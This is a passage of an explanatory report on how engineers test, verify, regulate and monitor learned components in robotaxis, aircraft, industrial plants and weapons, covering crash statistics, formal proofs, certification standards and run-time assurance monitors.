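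The software has also changed over those 271 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the older miles. Waymo pools all its software versions because smaller groups of miles would give weaker statistics, and replies that it evaluates every new version separately before release. The pooled record is good evidence about the company's cars in general but weaker evidence about the current software, because an update can introduce new faults.

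### Crashes nobody had planned for

Road testing also finds problems that the designers never thought to test for. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, sorts the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four groups in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026):

| Type of crash | Share | Anticipated in design? |
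|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the vehicle behind hits it | 50% | No |
| Another road user does something unexpected, and the car responds badly | 33% | No |
| Missed detection, such as a pole, a gate or a flooded road | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake, such as a poor path around a cyclist | 7% | Yes |

By her account, designers had anticipated only the two smallest groups. The other two, which accounted for 83 percent of the crashes, emerged after companies put the cars on real roads.

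Her main example of the second group is a 2023 accident in San Francisco. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, another robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but struck her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Its accelerometers had registered a collision just after its camera detected her, but the software did not combine the two facts. A human driver would probably not have moved the car.

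Cummings concludes that developers must test such systems physically, because simulations alone may never reveal failures like these. That seems right, since people who build a simulator can only include situations they think of. Her paper's larger subject is weapons, whose makers have far less data from public use to learn from than carmakers do.

She also doubts the claimed safety record, writing that "Any claims that AI is a better driver than humans are false". She argues that no car really drives itself, because every company relies on remote staff who interpret scenes for the cars or direct them. Waymo does use such staff, and says the car's software can contact them for extra information in unusual situations.

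This objection limits what the Waymo figures mean without refuting them. The service as a whole, including cars, software and remote helpers, injures fewer people per mile. The figures can't show how the same software would perform without the helpers, or in a machine that moves too fast for anyone to help.

Cummings's crash shares are also compatible with a low crash rate, because a share does not measure the total. In Waymo's own figures, its cars had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, and human drivers would have had about 169 over the same distance. These crashes make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes, which is close to Cummings's 50 percent. Waymo improves on human drivers least in this type of crash, as her analysis would lead one to expect, but it still has about half as many. A rear-end crash also does not prove a false detection. Some of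 the cars may have braked for something real while the driver behind was following too closely, which may be why Cummings calls these detections "possible".

### What a proof can cover

If testing can't show that a component meets the strictest targets, formal verification might. It is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried.

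The method works on neural networks, and a tiny one for the pressure vessel shows how. It takes the pressure x, in bar, and calculates two intermediate values:

a = max(0, x − 10) and b = max(0, x − 12).

It opens the valve whenever a − b/2 is greater than 1.5. The engineer wants to prove that the valve opens at every pressure from 12 to 15 bar. In that range neither value is negative before the "max" step, so a = x − 10 and b = x − 12, and the output is

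(x − 10) − (x − 12)/2 = x/2 − 4.

This is 2 at 12 bar and rises steadily to 3.5 at 15, so it always exceeds 1.5. The proof covers infinitely many pressures without testing any of them, and it holds even though nobody can say which part of the network carries out the requirement.

There are too many cases to check. Each "max" is either active or outputs zero, so two of them give up to four combinations, and 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number.

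Researchers have nevertheless verified networks of that size. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that issues advice on whether to turn and how sharply. Its designers first computed this advice as a table of about 2 gigabytes. Other engineers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both. Each has 300 "max" units and five outputs that score "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

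In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a program that splits the problem into cases only when necessary. They proved, for example, that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The program also found an encounter in which a network's advice violated a different property, and engineers can use such a finding to retrain the network.

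ACAS Xu suits this treatment unusually well. An engineer can write "straight ahead" and "flying towards the drone" as inequalities, because the first is a range of angles and the second is a range of headings. The table also gives the right answer for the encounters it covers, so the true function, which Pai calls g, is largely known. For most learned components it is not.

A proof that a network correctly recognises pedestrians would need a definition of a pedestrian in pixel values. Nobody has managed to write one, and if such a definition existed, there would be little need for the network.

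Engineers can prove a narrower claim, that the network's answer for one photograph labelled "pedestrian" will stay the same even if any or all of its pixels get slightly lighter or darker. Such a proof covers more images than anyone could test. It also rules out attacks like the faint pattern that made a network label a school bus an ostrich, as long as the pattern stays within the proven limit. But the proof covers only near-copies of that one photograph, so it doesn't apply to a different pedestrian, or to the same one in heavy rain.

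Proofs have another limit, which also applies to ACAS Xu. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the description may not match the real world. If a faulty sensor reports another aircraft at twice its real distance, the network may give exactly the advice it was proved to give, and the drone may still hit the other aircraft.

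### Nobody verifies human drivers either

Human operators have never met these standards. A driving test takes less than an hour, and no examiner can prove what a new driver will do in every situation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes that drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. It seems unfair to demand 342,000 years of evidence for a machine when a person can qualify to drive at 17 by passing a short test.

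This objection is largely right where a machine would take over a job that people now do. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. For a robotaxi, the relevant target is the human crash rate, and testing can show whether it meets that target, at least for crashes that cause injuries. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which deploying cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

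But a short driving test is enough for a person partly because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. Billions of them have driven, and someone who can handle a roundabout will almost certainly understand a police officer's raised hand, even if the test didn't include one. Engineers make the same kind of argument when a new product closely resembles an old and trusted one. The argument is much weaker for a learned component. Waymo's cars had a better injury record than human drivers across 271 million miles, but the company still had to recall them over police hand signals.

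Human errors are also more varied. One driver may misread a closed lane that another reads correctly, but the recalls covered Waymo's entire fleet. An airline that replaced all its pilots with copies of one very good pilot would have a similar problem.

In many control loops, the learned component would replace automatic equipment rather than a person. A network that took over from the vessel's emergency trip, for example, would have to match the trip's failure rate, so comparing it with a tired operator would be irrelevant.

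## Where do regulators keep learned components out of control, and where do they let them in?

American and European regulators have no general ban on learned components in industrial plants or aircraft. But an aircraft maker must show that a system is safe before an airline may fly with it, and regulators and industry have not yet settled how to do that for a neural network. The main joint guidance on AI in industrial plants is voluntary.

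### Industrial plants

On December 3, 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. Its strongest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and can mislead an operator with a plausible but false answer.

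Their advice on AI in general is milder. They advise plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because a model may respond too slowly. The guidance doesn't forbid such control. It neither creates legal requirements nor overrides existing ones, so a plant that must have a SIL 2 trip still needs one.

The guidance sets out where AI is or could be useful, using the Purdue model, a common way of arranging a plant's computers in levels from the machinery up to the offices:

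| Level | What is there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supply data for training models and spotting unusual readings |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predictions of when equipment needs maintenance, and recommendations to operators |
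| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve office work, and analysis of plant data |

The vessel's pressure controller would be at level 1, where some modern controllers already run small learned models. A model that spots anomalies may only raise an alarm, but one that balances loads or maintains a safe state takes part in control. Learned components are therefore already inside some industrial control loops, though not necessarily in a safety-critical control path. If a separate trip and a spring-loaded valve still protect the vessel, a bad command from the model may waste energy or stop production without hurting anyone.

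Language models typically appear at the top of the network hierarchy, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA prefers that the plant send data out and that the AI system have no standing connection back in. This setup prevents a language model from opening a valve, though the model can still write a bad maintenance plan.

The guidance gives the example of a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The risk it lists is that a wrong prediction leads the company to replace equipment too early. That would be expensive, but a mechanic has weeks to inspect the generator before anyone acts on the prediction.

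Even this use can go wrong if false alarms are common. CISA tells operators to compare the false alarm rate with how often real faults occur. As a made-up example, suppose one in 1,000 generator checks comes before a real failure, and a model catches 99 percent of those failures but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy generators. It would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one, and the mechanics might stop taking it seriously.

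Where AI does change control logic, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, and points at which a person must intervene. It also recommends that owners set limits beyond which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

### Nuclear plants and nuclear weapons

A reactor's shutdown system is among the most strictly regulated systems in industry. In a report on the characterisation of AI, Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, identifies a lack of traceability of design intent. An engineer would have the same difficulty finding R1 inside a trained network. The report's overview of international standards lists standards on AI and functional safety, AI management, and road vehicles, but none written specifically for nuclear plants.

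Governments have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, regardless of how the software is built. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out those decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the US Congress made it policy in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use them.

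The first two are political statements, not treaties, and give other countries no way to check compliance. The third is American law, but it states a policy and doesn't bind other countries.

Even when a person makes the decision, AI may still supply the information they base it on. A leader with a few minutes to respond to a reported attack may have little choice but to trust a warning system. The 2022 pledge covers actions that inform the decision, but a system could satisfy it by having a person review a learned component's output without enough time to check it.

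### Why neural networks don't fit aviation's software standard

DO-178C, the current version of aviation's software standard, relies on engineers being able to trace every piece of code to a requirement. According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. The designers of a neural network can explain how they trained it, but usually not why a particular one of its millions of numbers has the value it does.

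Checking that tests have run every line of code is also less informative for a neural network than for other software. Engineers do this for critical software because an untested line may hide a mistake. But a neural network's program is mostly a short set of multiplications and additions, repeated many times. Processing a single picture may run nearly all of it, which shows very little about how the network will handle the next picture.

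The order of work is different too. Under conventional standards, engineers complete and document each phase before they start the next, whereas developers of a learned component train it, look at the errors, change the data and train it again. Engineers often draw the conventional process as a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how EASA, the European aviation regulator, extends the V into a W. The extra steps cover training the model, gathering evidence about how it learned, and verifying the result.

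Aviation's standards body EUROCAE gives a different explanation, attributing "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems on the web page of its AI working group, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*. That explanation is wrong for a frozen image network, where the difficulty is that nothing links the network's behaviour to its requirements.

DO-178C is an industry standard, not a law. As the FAA describes them, the underlying American regulations require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. They don't mention neural networks. A manufacturer may propose a new way to comply, but must then develop the method and get the FAA to agree to it. The agency recognises that uncertainty about which methods are acceptable keeps products off the market. It writes on its *Technical Discipline* page that assuring machine learning systems "cannot rely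 on traditional aviation design assurance".

The FAA intends to start with lower-risk uses of AI and learn from them. It plans separate methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the agency worries learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its initial safety. The roadmap doesn't rule out control, and the FAA says AI may have "a degree of control authority over specific flight functions", although its designer stays accountable.

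The FAA notes that the newest aircraft collision-avoidance standards, known as ACAS X, use weighted risk models developed through machine learning, while the older system used rules that engineers designed around particular scenarios. Engineers can store the resulting advice in a table, as they did for ACAS Xu, and examine it in advance. They can't do this for a neural network that processes camera images.

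### Europe's proposed rules

EASA has gone further towards rules written for AI. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much a person takes part:

| EASA level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information | Does not use it directly, and it has no link to decisions |
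| 1 | Helps with information, analysis or decisions | Decides |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Works with it and oversees it |
| 3 | Performs automated operations | Has little or no chance to intervene in real time |

FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit program from Kairós Aeroespacial, is an example of level 1. It helps a crew compare options in an unusual situation, but the company stresses that the pilot still makes the decision.

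These levels do not replace assurance levels. A level 1 system could still need strict assurance if its bad advice could lead a pilot to crash. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on November 10, 2025, would turn the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation. It covers levels 1 and 2, with general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA plans a second proposal to apply this framework to particular parts of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. Manufacturers don't have to follow the framework while it is still a proposal.

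On June 3, 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to level 3, including operations in which the person responsible is remote or absent. The paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA took comments until August 12. The paper is a step toward rules, but it doesn't authorise any aircraft to fly without supervision.

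Under EASA's approach, a software tool that engineers use on the ground may not need approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk. The distinction is similar to the one between software that opens a valve and software that asks an operator to look at a second gauge.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has consulted on a special condition for machine learning. A special condition is an extra requirement for a feature that existing specifications don't cover. The CAA considers the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for systems that use machine learning.

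### The missing standard

Since 2019, EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International have run a joint committee to write the standard manufacturers need for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning and for gathering evidence that those systems are safe. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The committee's first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards fall short. In December 2024 the committee published a list of agreed terms. A draft of the standard went out for comment on August 1, 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That same month, SAE International's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), listed June 2026 as the target publication date.

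The committee missed that target. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target date of December 31. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

### How far approval has got

Researchers have shown that some learned components can meet the existing standards at the lower assurance levels. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk in NASA's archive, describes a way to develop a neural network that satisfies every objective of the current standards at levels C and D. According to the talk, machine learning had no recognised way to comply, even at these levels. Christensen and colleagues cite similar work up to level C, including a network that classifies runway signs, but write that the standard verification methods are not enough at higher levels. This work shows that an applicant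 could plausibly produce the required documents, but it does not amount to approval of a product.

The 3/p rule suggests why level C may be a natural place to stop. Level C corresponds to a "major" failure, which the FAA allows about once in 100,000 flight hours, so a test would need 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year would take three years to complete it. For a "hazardous" failure, at level B, the same fleet would take 300 years. Aviation regulators don't approve software by counting failures, but if they were asked to accept an unfamiliar kind of evidence at level C, they could at least compare it with test results.

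There may be a way past level C when engineers already know every right answer. Christensen and colleagues work on simplified versions of the ACAS X tables. The 2-gigabyte table for ACAS Xu is already a heavily reduced one, but it still doesn't fit on a recent flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Their solution, called a Safety Net, takes three steps:

1. They train a small neural network to reproduce the table.
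2. They run it on every entry and store the right answer for each one it gets wrong.
3. In flight, the system checks the stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none.

The best networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the table's entries, and the stored corrections covered the rest. The combined system was nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. It matches the table's advice at every listed value of distance, angle and so on, but real encounters usually fall between those values. Nobody has a complete table for checking a network that uses a camera to look for other aircraft.

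PilotEye faces this problem, though it may have come closer than any other learned product to approval for a safety-critical job in civil aircraft. Developed by the Swiss company Daedalean, it uses a neural network to scan camera images for gliders, birds and other hazards, and alerts the pilot. It supplements existing traffic-warning equipment and doesn't steer the aircraft.

Daedalean applied in December 2021 for approval of PilotEye, its traffic-detection system, and planned to have it approved at level C in 2023. For 2024 it planned a level B landing system that would control the aircraft directly in an emergency. The date for PilotEye slipped to early 2025, according to Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, and then to the end of 2025, according to AIN (2025). By the autumn of 2025 PilotEye had passed two of four audits. *Daedalean PilotEye*,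 an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, noted that no safety-critical AI had yet received approval in civil aviation. PilotEye seems not to have received approval by early December 2026.

The same article quotes Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, as saying that the trained network is fixed and deterministic, and adds that this makes it "always predictable". That doesn't follow, because a pilot can't know beforehand which glider the network will miss.

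In December 2025 the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. ASDNews (2025) reported that work on civil aviation would continue and that the purchase would speed up military uses, including seekers (the sensors that guide weapons to their targets) for interceptors and cruise missiles. Gouverneur became head of Destinus's military programmes. Daedalean had spent four years seeking approval for a device that warns pilots, and could now apply its expertise to devices that steer missiles, which don't go through civil certification.

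### Is the obstacle technical, or only a missing standard?

Some people in the industry think aviation already has most of the assurance methods it needs. One speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* says, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." He argues that engineers should judge each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

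This is a reasonable view of a system like PilotEye. The pilot keeps looking out of the window, other equipment also detects traffic, and flight tests can measure how often the camera misses something. An agreed standard would probably help a good deal, because Daedalean and the regulators had to work out what evidence to require while reviewing the product. But the lack of a standard may not be the only reason for the missed dates, since the evidence itself may also have taken longer to produce than Daedalean expected.

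The argument is much weaker for a network that would land an airliner with no pilot to take over. Testing can't show that its behaviour meets the one-in-a-billion limit, and reviewers can't trace its requirements into the code as they can with ordinary software. ED-324 could set out what evidence an applicant must submit, but it wouldn't let anyone predict what a network will do with an image it hasn't been tested on. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, recommends new standards and certification processes, but finds that engineers also need better ways to manage uncertainty in the models.

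Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified US Air Force fighter, but safety pilots were aboard and could take over, so these experimental flights don't settle the question either.

Robotaxis were allowed onto public roads before anyone had solved the technical problem, but they are judged against the human crash rate. An airliner's automatic controls have to meet a far lower failure rate. Nobody yet knows how to show that a learned replacement would meet it, unless engineers can check the replacement against a complete set of right answers, as they can with the collision-avoidance tables.

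## Can a monitor make an unpredictable component safe to use?

Engineers may not need to show that a learned component is safe if they can stop it from doing anything dangerous. In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller and switches to a backup before the controller breaks a safety limit. The monitor and backup then have to meet the strict standard of evidence that nobody can meet for a large neural network.

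### Checking an answer instead of trusting it

The best-known version comes from Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, whose paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" appeared in 2001 (Crenshaw, 2008). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a slow sorting program she has proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. She can still use the fast one if she prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, sets a timer, and has a short verified program check that the result is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

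This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. A control command is harder to check, and Sha accepts that there may be no way to tell whether one is correct. The monitor therefore checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state that the simple controller can handle. This check rejects any command that might lead to instability, though it can let through clumsy or pointless ones.

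Sha calls this arrangement the Simplex architecture. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a simpler one based on the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the simpler one can manage. Sha also describes a flight guidance system approved only to level C that steers an autopilot approved to level A. The same arrangement could suit learned components, since conventional evidence for them has reached only about level C.

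### A dive towards a floor

Suppose an untrusted controller is flying an aircraft that must stay above 3,000 metres. The aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second. The backup is a fixed manoeuvre that levels the wings and pulls up, and the aircraft loses another 400 metres before it stops descending. The monitor checks the altitude every 0.1 seconds, during which the aircraft falls 10 metres. The monitor must therefore take over by

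3,000 + 400 + (100 × 0.1) = 3,410 metres.

In the worst case, the aircraft is just above 3,410 metres at one check, and the monitor leaves the controller in charge. At the next check, the aircraft is just above 3,400 metres, and the monitor starts the recovery, which ends just above 3,000 metres.

At 3,200 metres the aircraft would still be above the floor, but it could no longer avoid going through it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but will. A monitor must therefore keep the machine within the states from which it can still recover, which are only some of the states that break no rule.

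The takeover altitude also depends on speed. If the pull-up provides the same upward acceleration, the height lost grows with the square of the descent rate. At 200 metres a second, the recovery takes 1,600 metres and the monitor must act by 4,620 metres. If the altimeter can read 50 metres too high, the takeover altitude must be 50 metres higher, and higher still if the controller can steepen the dive between checks.

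The calculation holds for any controller, whether it is a neural network, a tired pilot or a random number generator, as long as the aircraft can't exceed the assumed descent rate. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor therefore gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the controller.

### What ground-collision avoidance has taught engineers

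American F-16s have carried a monitor of this kind, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. The system leveled the wings, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

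Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the collision-avoidance system off, so the designers had pilots fly towards the ground and recorded when they felt they had to pull up. They concluded that pilots wouldn't consider a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A larger margin would have given no protection if it had led pilots to turn the system off.

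The monitor can also fail, so Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" With faulty navigation data, this system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it has separate checks on its inputs and doesn't act if those checks detect a failure. Engineers can also test a monitor apart from the component it will supervise. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, a 2022 hazard analysis for a hypothetical flight test, includes tests in which a scripted controller replaces the neural network.

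Monitors can also conflict. An aircraft may have one monitor that keeps it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it inside a permitted area. In one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the system gives priority to avoiding the ground, even if the aircraft then leaves the area.

They also warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Suppose a monitor fails one time in 100,000 when needed, the best that SIL 4 allows for. To meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the learned controller could need the monitor to intervene no more than once in 10,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, engineers could support that claim with 30,000 hours of flying without an intervention, a long but feasible test. A good monitor can thus lower the reliability that engineers must demonstrate for the controller to a level they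 can test. This holds only if the monitor isn't more likely to fail in the same situations where the controller does.

### Learned pilots in a dogfight

The US Air Force used this approach when it let machine-learning software fly a fighter. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, installed machine-learning agents in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight controls. In September 2023 the agents flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

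The agents had learned from billions of simulated runs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, they consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. Engineers added one before the live flights.

The aircraft's main protection was a set of "safety trips", which engineers had proven in the late 1990s and left unchanged. The trips monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. The safety pilots could also disconnect the software themselves. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but considered every flight "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16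 normally.

With these protections in place, the team could change the software quickly. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The Air Force had previously kept machine learning out of such systems, partly because there was no independent control over it.

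The dogfights started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a safety pilot would have had little more than a second to react before the aircraft met. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the software during the dogfights.

The flights showed that engineers can put frequently changing learned software in control of a fast aircraft without first proving it safe, but they did not show that the software was reliable. Under the 3/p rule, even 21 flights without a failure would support only the claim that the software fails on fewer than one flight in seven, and only if the same software flew every time. Kohler's account mentions only the pilots' switch, so we can't tell from it how often the automatic trips intervened.

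The flights also provide little public evidence about combat performance. DARPA's programme manager declined to give the dogfight results because they were classified. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The safety trips kept the X-62A within its operating limits, but that does not establish whether the aircraft ahead is an enemy.

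### Sharing control

A safety trip ends the manoeuvre, which can be a nuisance when the aircraft has only come near a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that takes control gradually. It combines two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

When the aircraft is well away from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin shrinks, λ rises. The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees, and λ reaches 1 at the edge of the set of states from which that turn can still keep the aircraft within its limits.

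In September 2024 the team flew this monitor on the X-62A. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, such as a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700. The monitor passed all 14 tests, although the g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The team's mathematical model had ruled out any overshoot, but the real aircraft responded to commands with a slight delay. The overshoot was harmless, but it shows that the guarantee applies to the model and that a real aircraft needs extra margin.

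The flights tested the monitor with a human pilot, not a machine-learning system. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor that supervised a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Monitors for systems that see

An altimeter gives altitude as a single number, but a driverless car has to detect obstacles, which developers usually leave to learned components. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier monitor that detects obstacles by applying ordinary geometry to laser range measurements. The monitor is certain to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, so engineers can calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. When the learned system misses an obstacle, the monitor brakes the car to a stop.

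This earlier monitor can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops for some harmless ones. In the new design, called Synergistic Simplex, the monitor also uses the learned system's detection of lane markings. The researchers tested both monitors in simulation, making the learned system miss a parked obstacle:

| Monitor | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
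|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier design | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulation, the monitor passed the obstacle's location to the car's route planner before braking. The car then completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

These results assume that obstacles don't move, the sensors work and the lane detection is correct. The proof allows the monitor to use lane detection because lane detection and the learned obstacle detector don't depend on each other. But both use the same sensor data, so glare or fog could plausibly disrupt both. By the paper's calculation, the new design is riskier than the earlier one when both fail. That added risk seems a reasonable trade for a car that would otherwise keep stopping for no reason, but it makes the guarantee narrower than "no collisions".

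The Safety Net that Christensen and colleagues built for collision avoidance checks a neural network before the flight against a complete table of right answers, and lists corrections where the two differ. Even a poor network could be made to match the table this way, though it would need more corrections. In flight, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest one in the table. The tables are simplified, and for horizontal manoeuvres a full version would have roughly 10,000 times as many entries in each part.

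When no such table exists, a monitor may still be able to use a single known fact. Valentin and colleagues' landing monitor uses the runway's dimensions. In one case the network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. The monitor could detect this because a runway of that size would not look like that from any position. But if the network shifts all the corners consistently, they may match the runway as seen from somewhere else, and the monitor will then accept a false position.

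### Why a target is harder to check than an altitude

An engineer could easily write a monitor for some limits on a weapon. It could abort the attack if the weapon leaves a marked area, flies for more than 20 minutes or drops below a set altitude too early. Each check compares a measurement from a navigation unit, clock or altimeter with a number chosen before launch. The checks depend on trustworthy sensors, which may be difficult to ensure when an enemy is jamming satellite navigation.

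Sorting is easy to monitor because checking the answer takes less work than finding it, but checking whether an object is a lawful target is about as hard as identifying it in the first place. Suppose a learned component labels a vehicle as a tank. To check the label, the monitor would have to work out from sensor data what the vehicle is, which is the problem the learned component was there to solve. If engineers had a simple, verified program that could do this, they would use it instead of the learned component. They could add a second neural network, but images that fool one network are more likely to fool the other, as Littlewood and Strigini explained for ordinary programs.

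Bansal and colleagues' car avoids this difficulty because it should not hit anything in its lane. The earlier monitor they build on checks only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. A weapon is supposed to hit something, so detecting an object in its path isn't enough to decide whether the attack should continue.

Partial checks can still help. A monitor could prevent some absurd mistakes by rejecting objects too small or too fast to be a tank, though a bus might pass this check. It could also call off an attack on an aircraft that sends the correct coded reply to a friendly signal. But the lack of a reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because civilian aircraft don't carry the military codes and a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

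A correct warning must also come early enough to act on. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second is half a second from impact when it is 150 metres away. By then it may be unable to turn away, like the aircraft at 3,200 metres, which hasn't yet done any harm but can no longer avoid it.

An area limit can sometimes replace the identity check. If a commander knows that the only vessel in a stretch of sea is an enemy warship, a monitor that keeps the weapon inside that area largely prevents it from attacking the wrong target. On a road, a bus may drive into the area after launch, and the monitor would not stop the weapon from attacking it, because the weapon would still be inside the limit. The protection therefore depends on what people know about the area and how long that knowledge stays accurate, which is one reason legal proposals limit both the area and the duration of an attack.

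## How does a weapon lock on to a target, and how well does it work?

With most target-locking weapons, a pilot or soldier selects the target, and the weapon keeps its sensor on that object and steers into it. Other weapons also select the target, and some have done so for decades. A weapon's hit rate may not show how well it selects targets, because it can follow an object accurately even when it has selected the wrong one.

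### From detection to impact

A target lock is the state in which a weapon's sensor keeps following one chosen object and steers the weapon towards it. It is part of a longer sequence:

| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An object stands out from its background | A person watching video, a fixed rule about heat or speed, or a trained model |
| Choose | The object becomes the target | A person, a fixed rule or a trained model |
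| Lock | The weapon records where the object is and what it looks like | Usually conventional software |
| Follow | The software finds the object again in each new image | Conventional software, a trained model or both |
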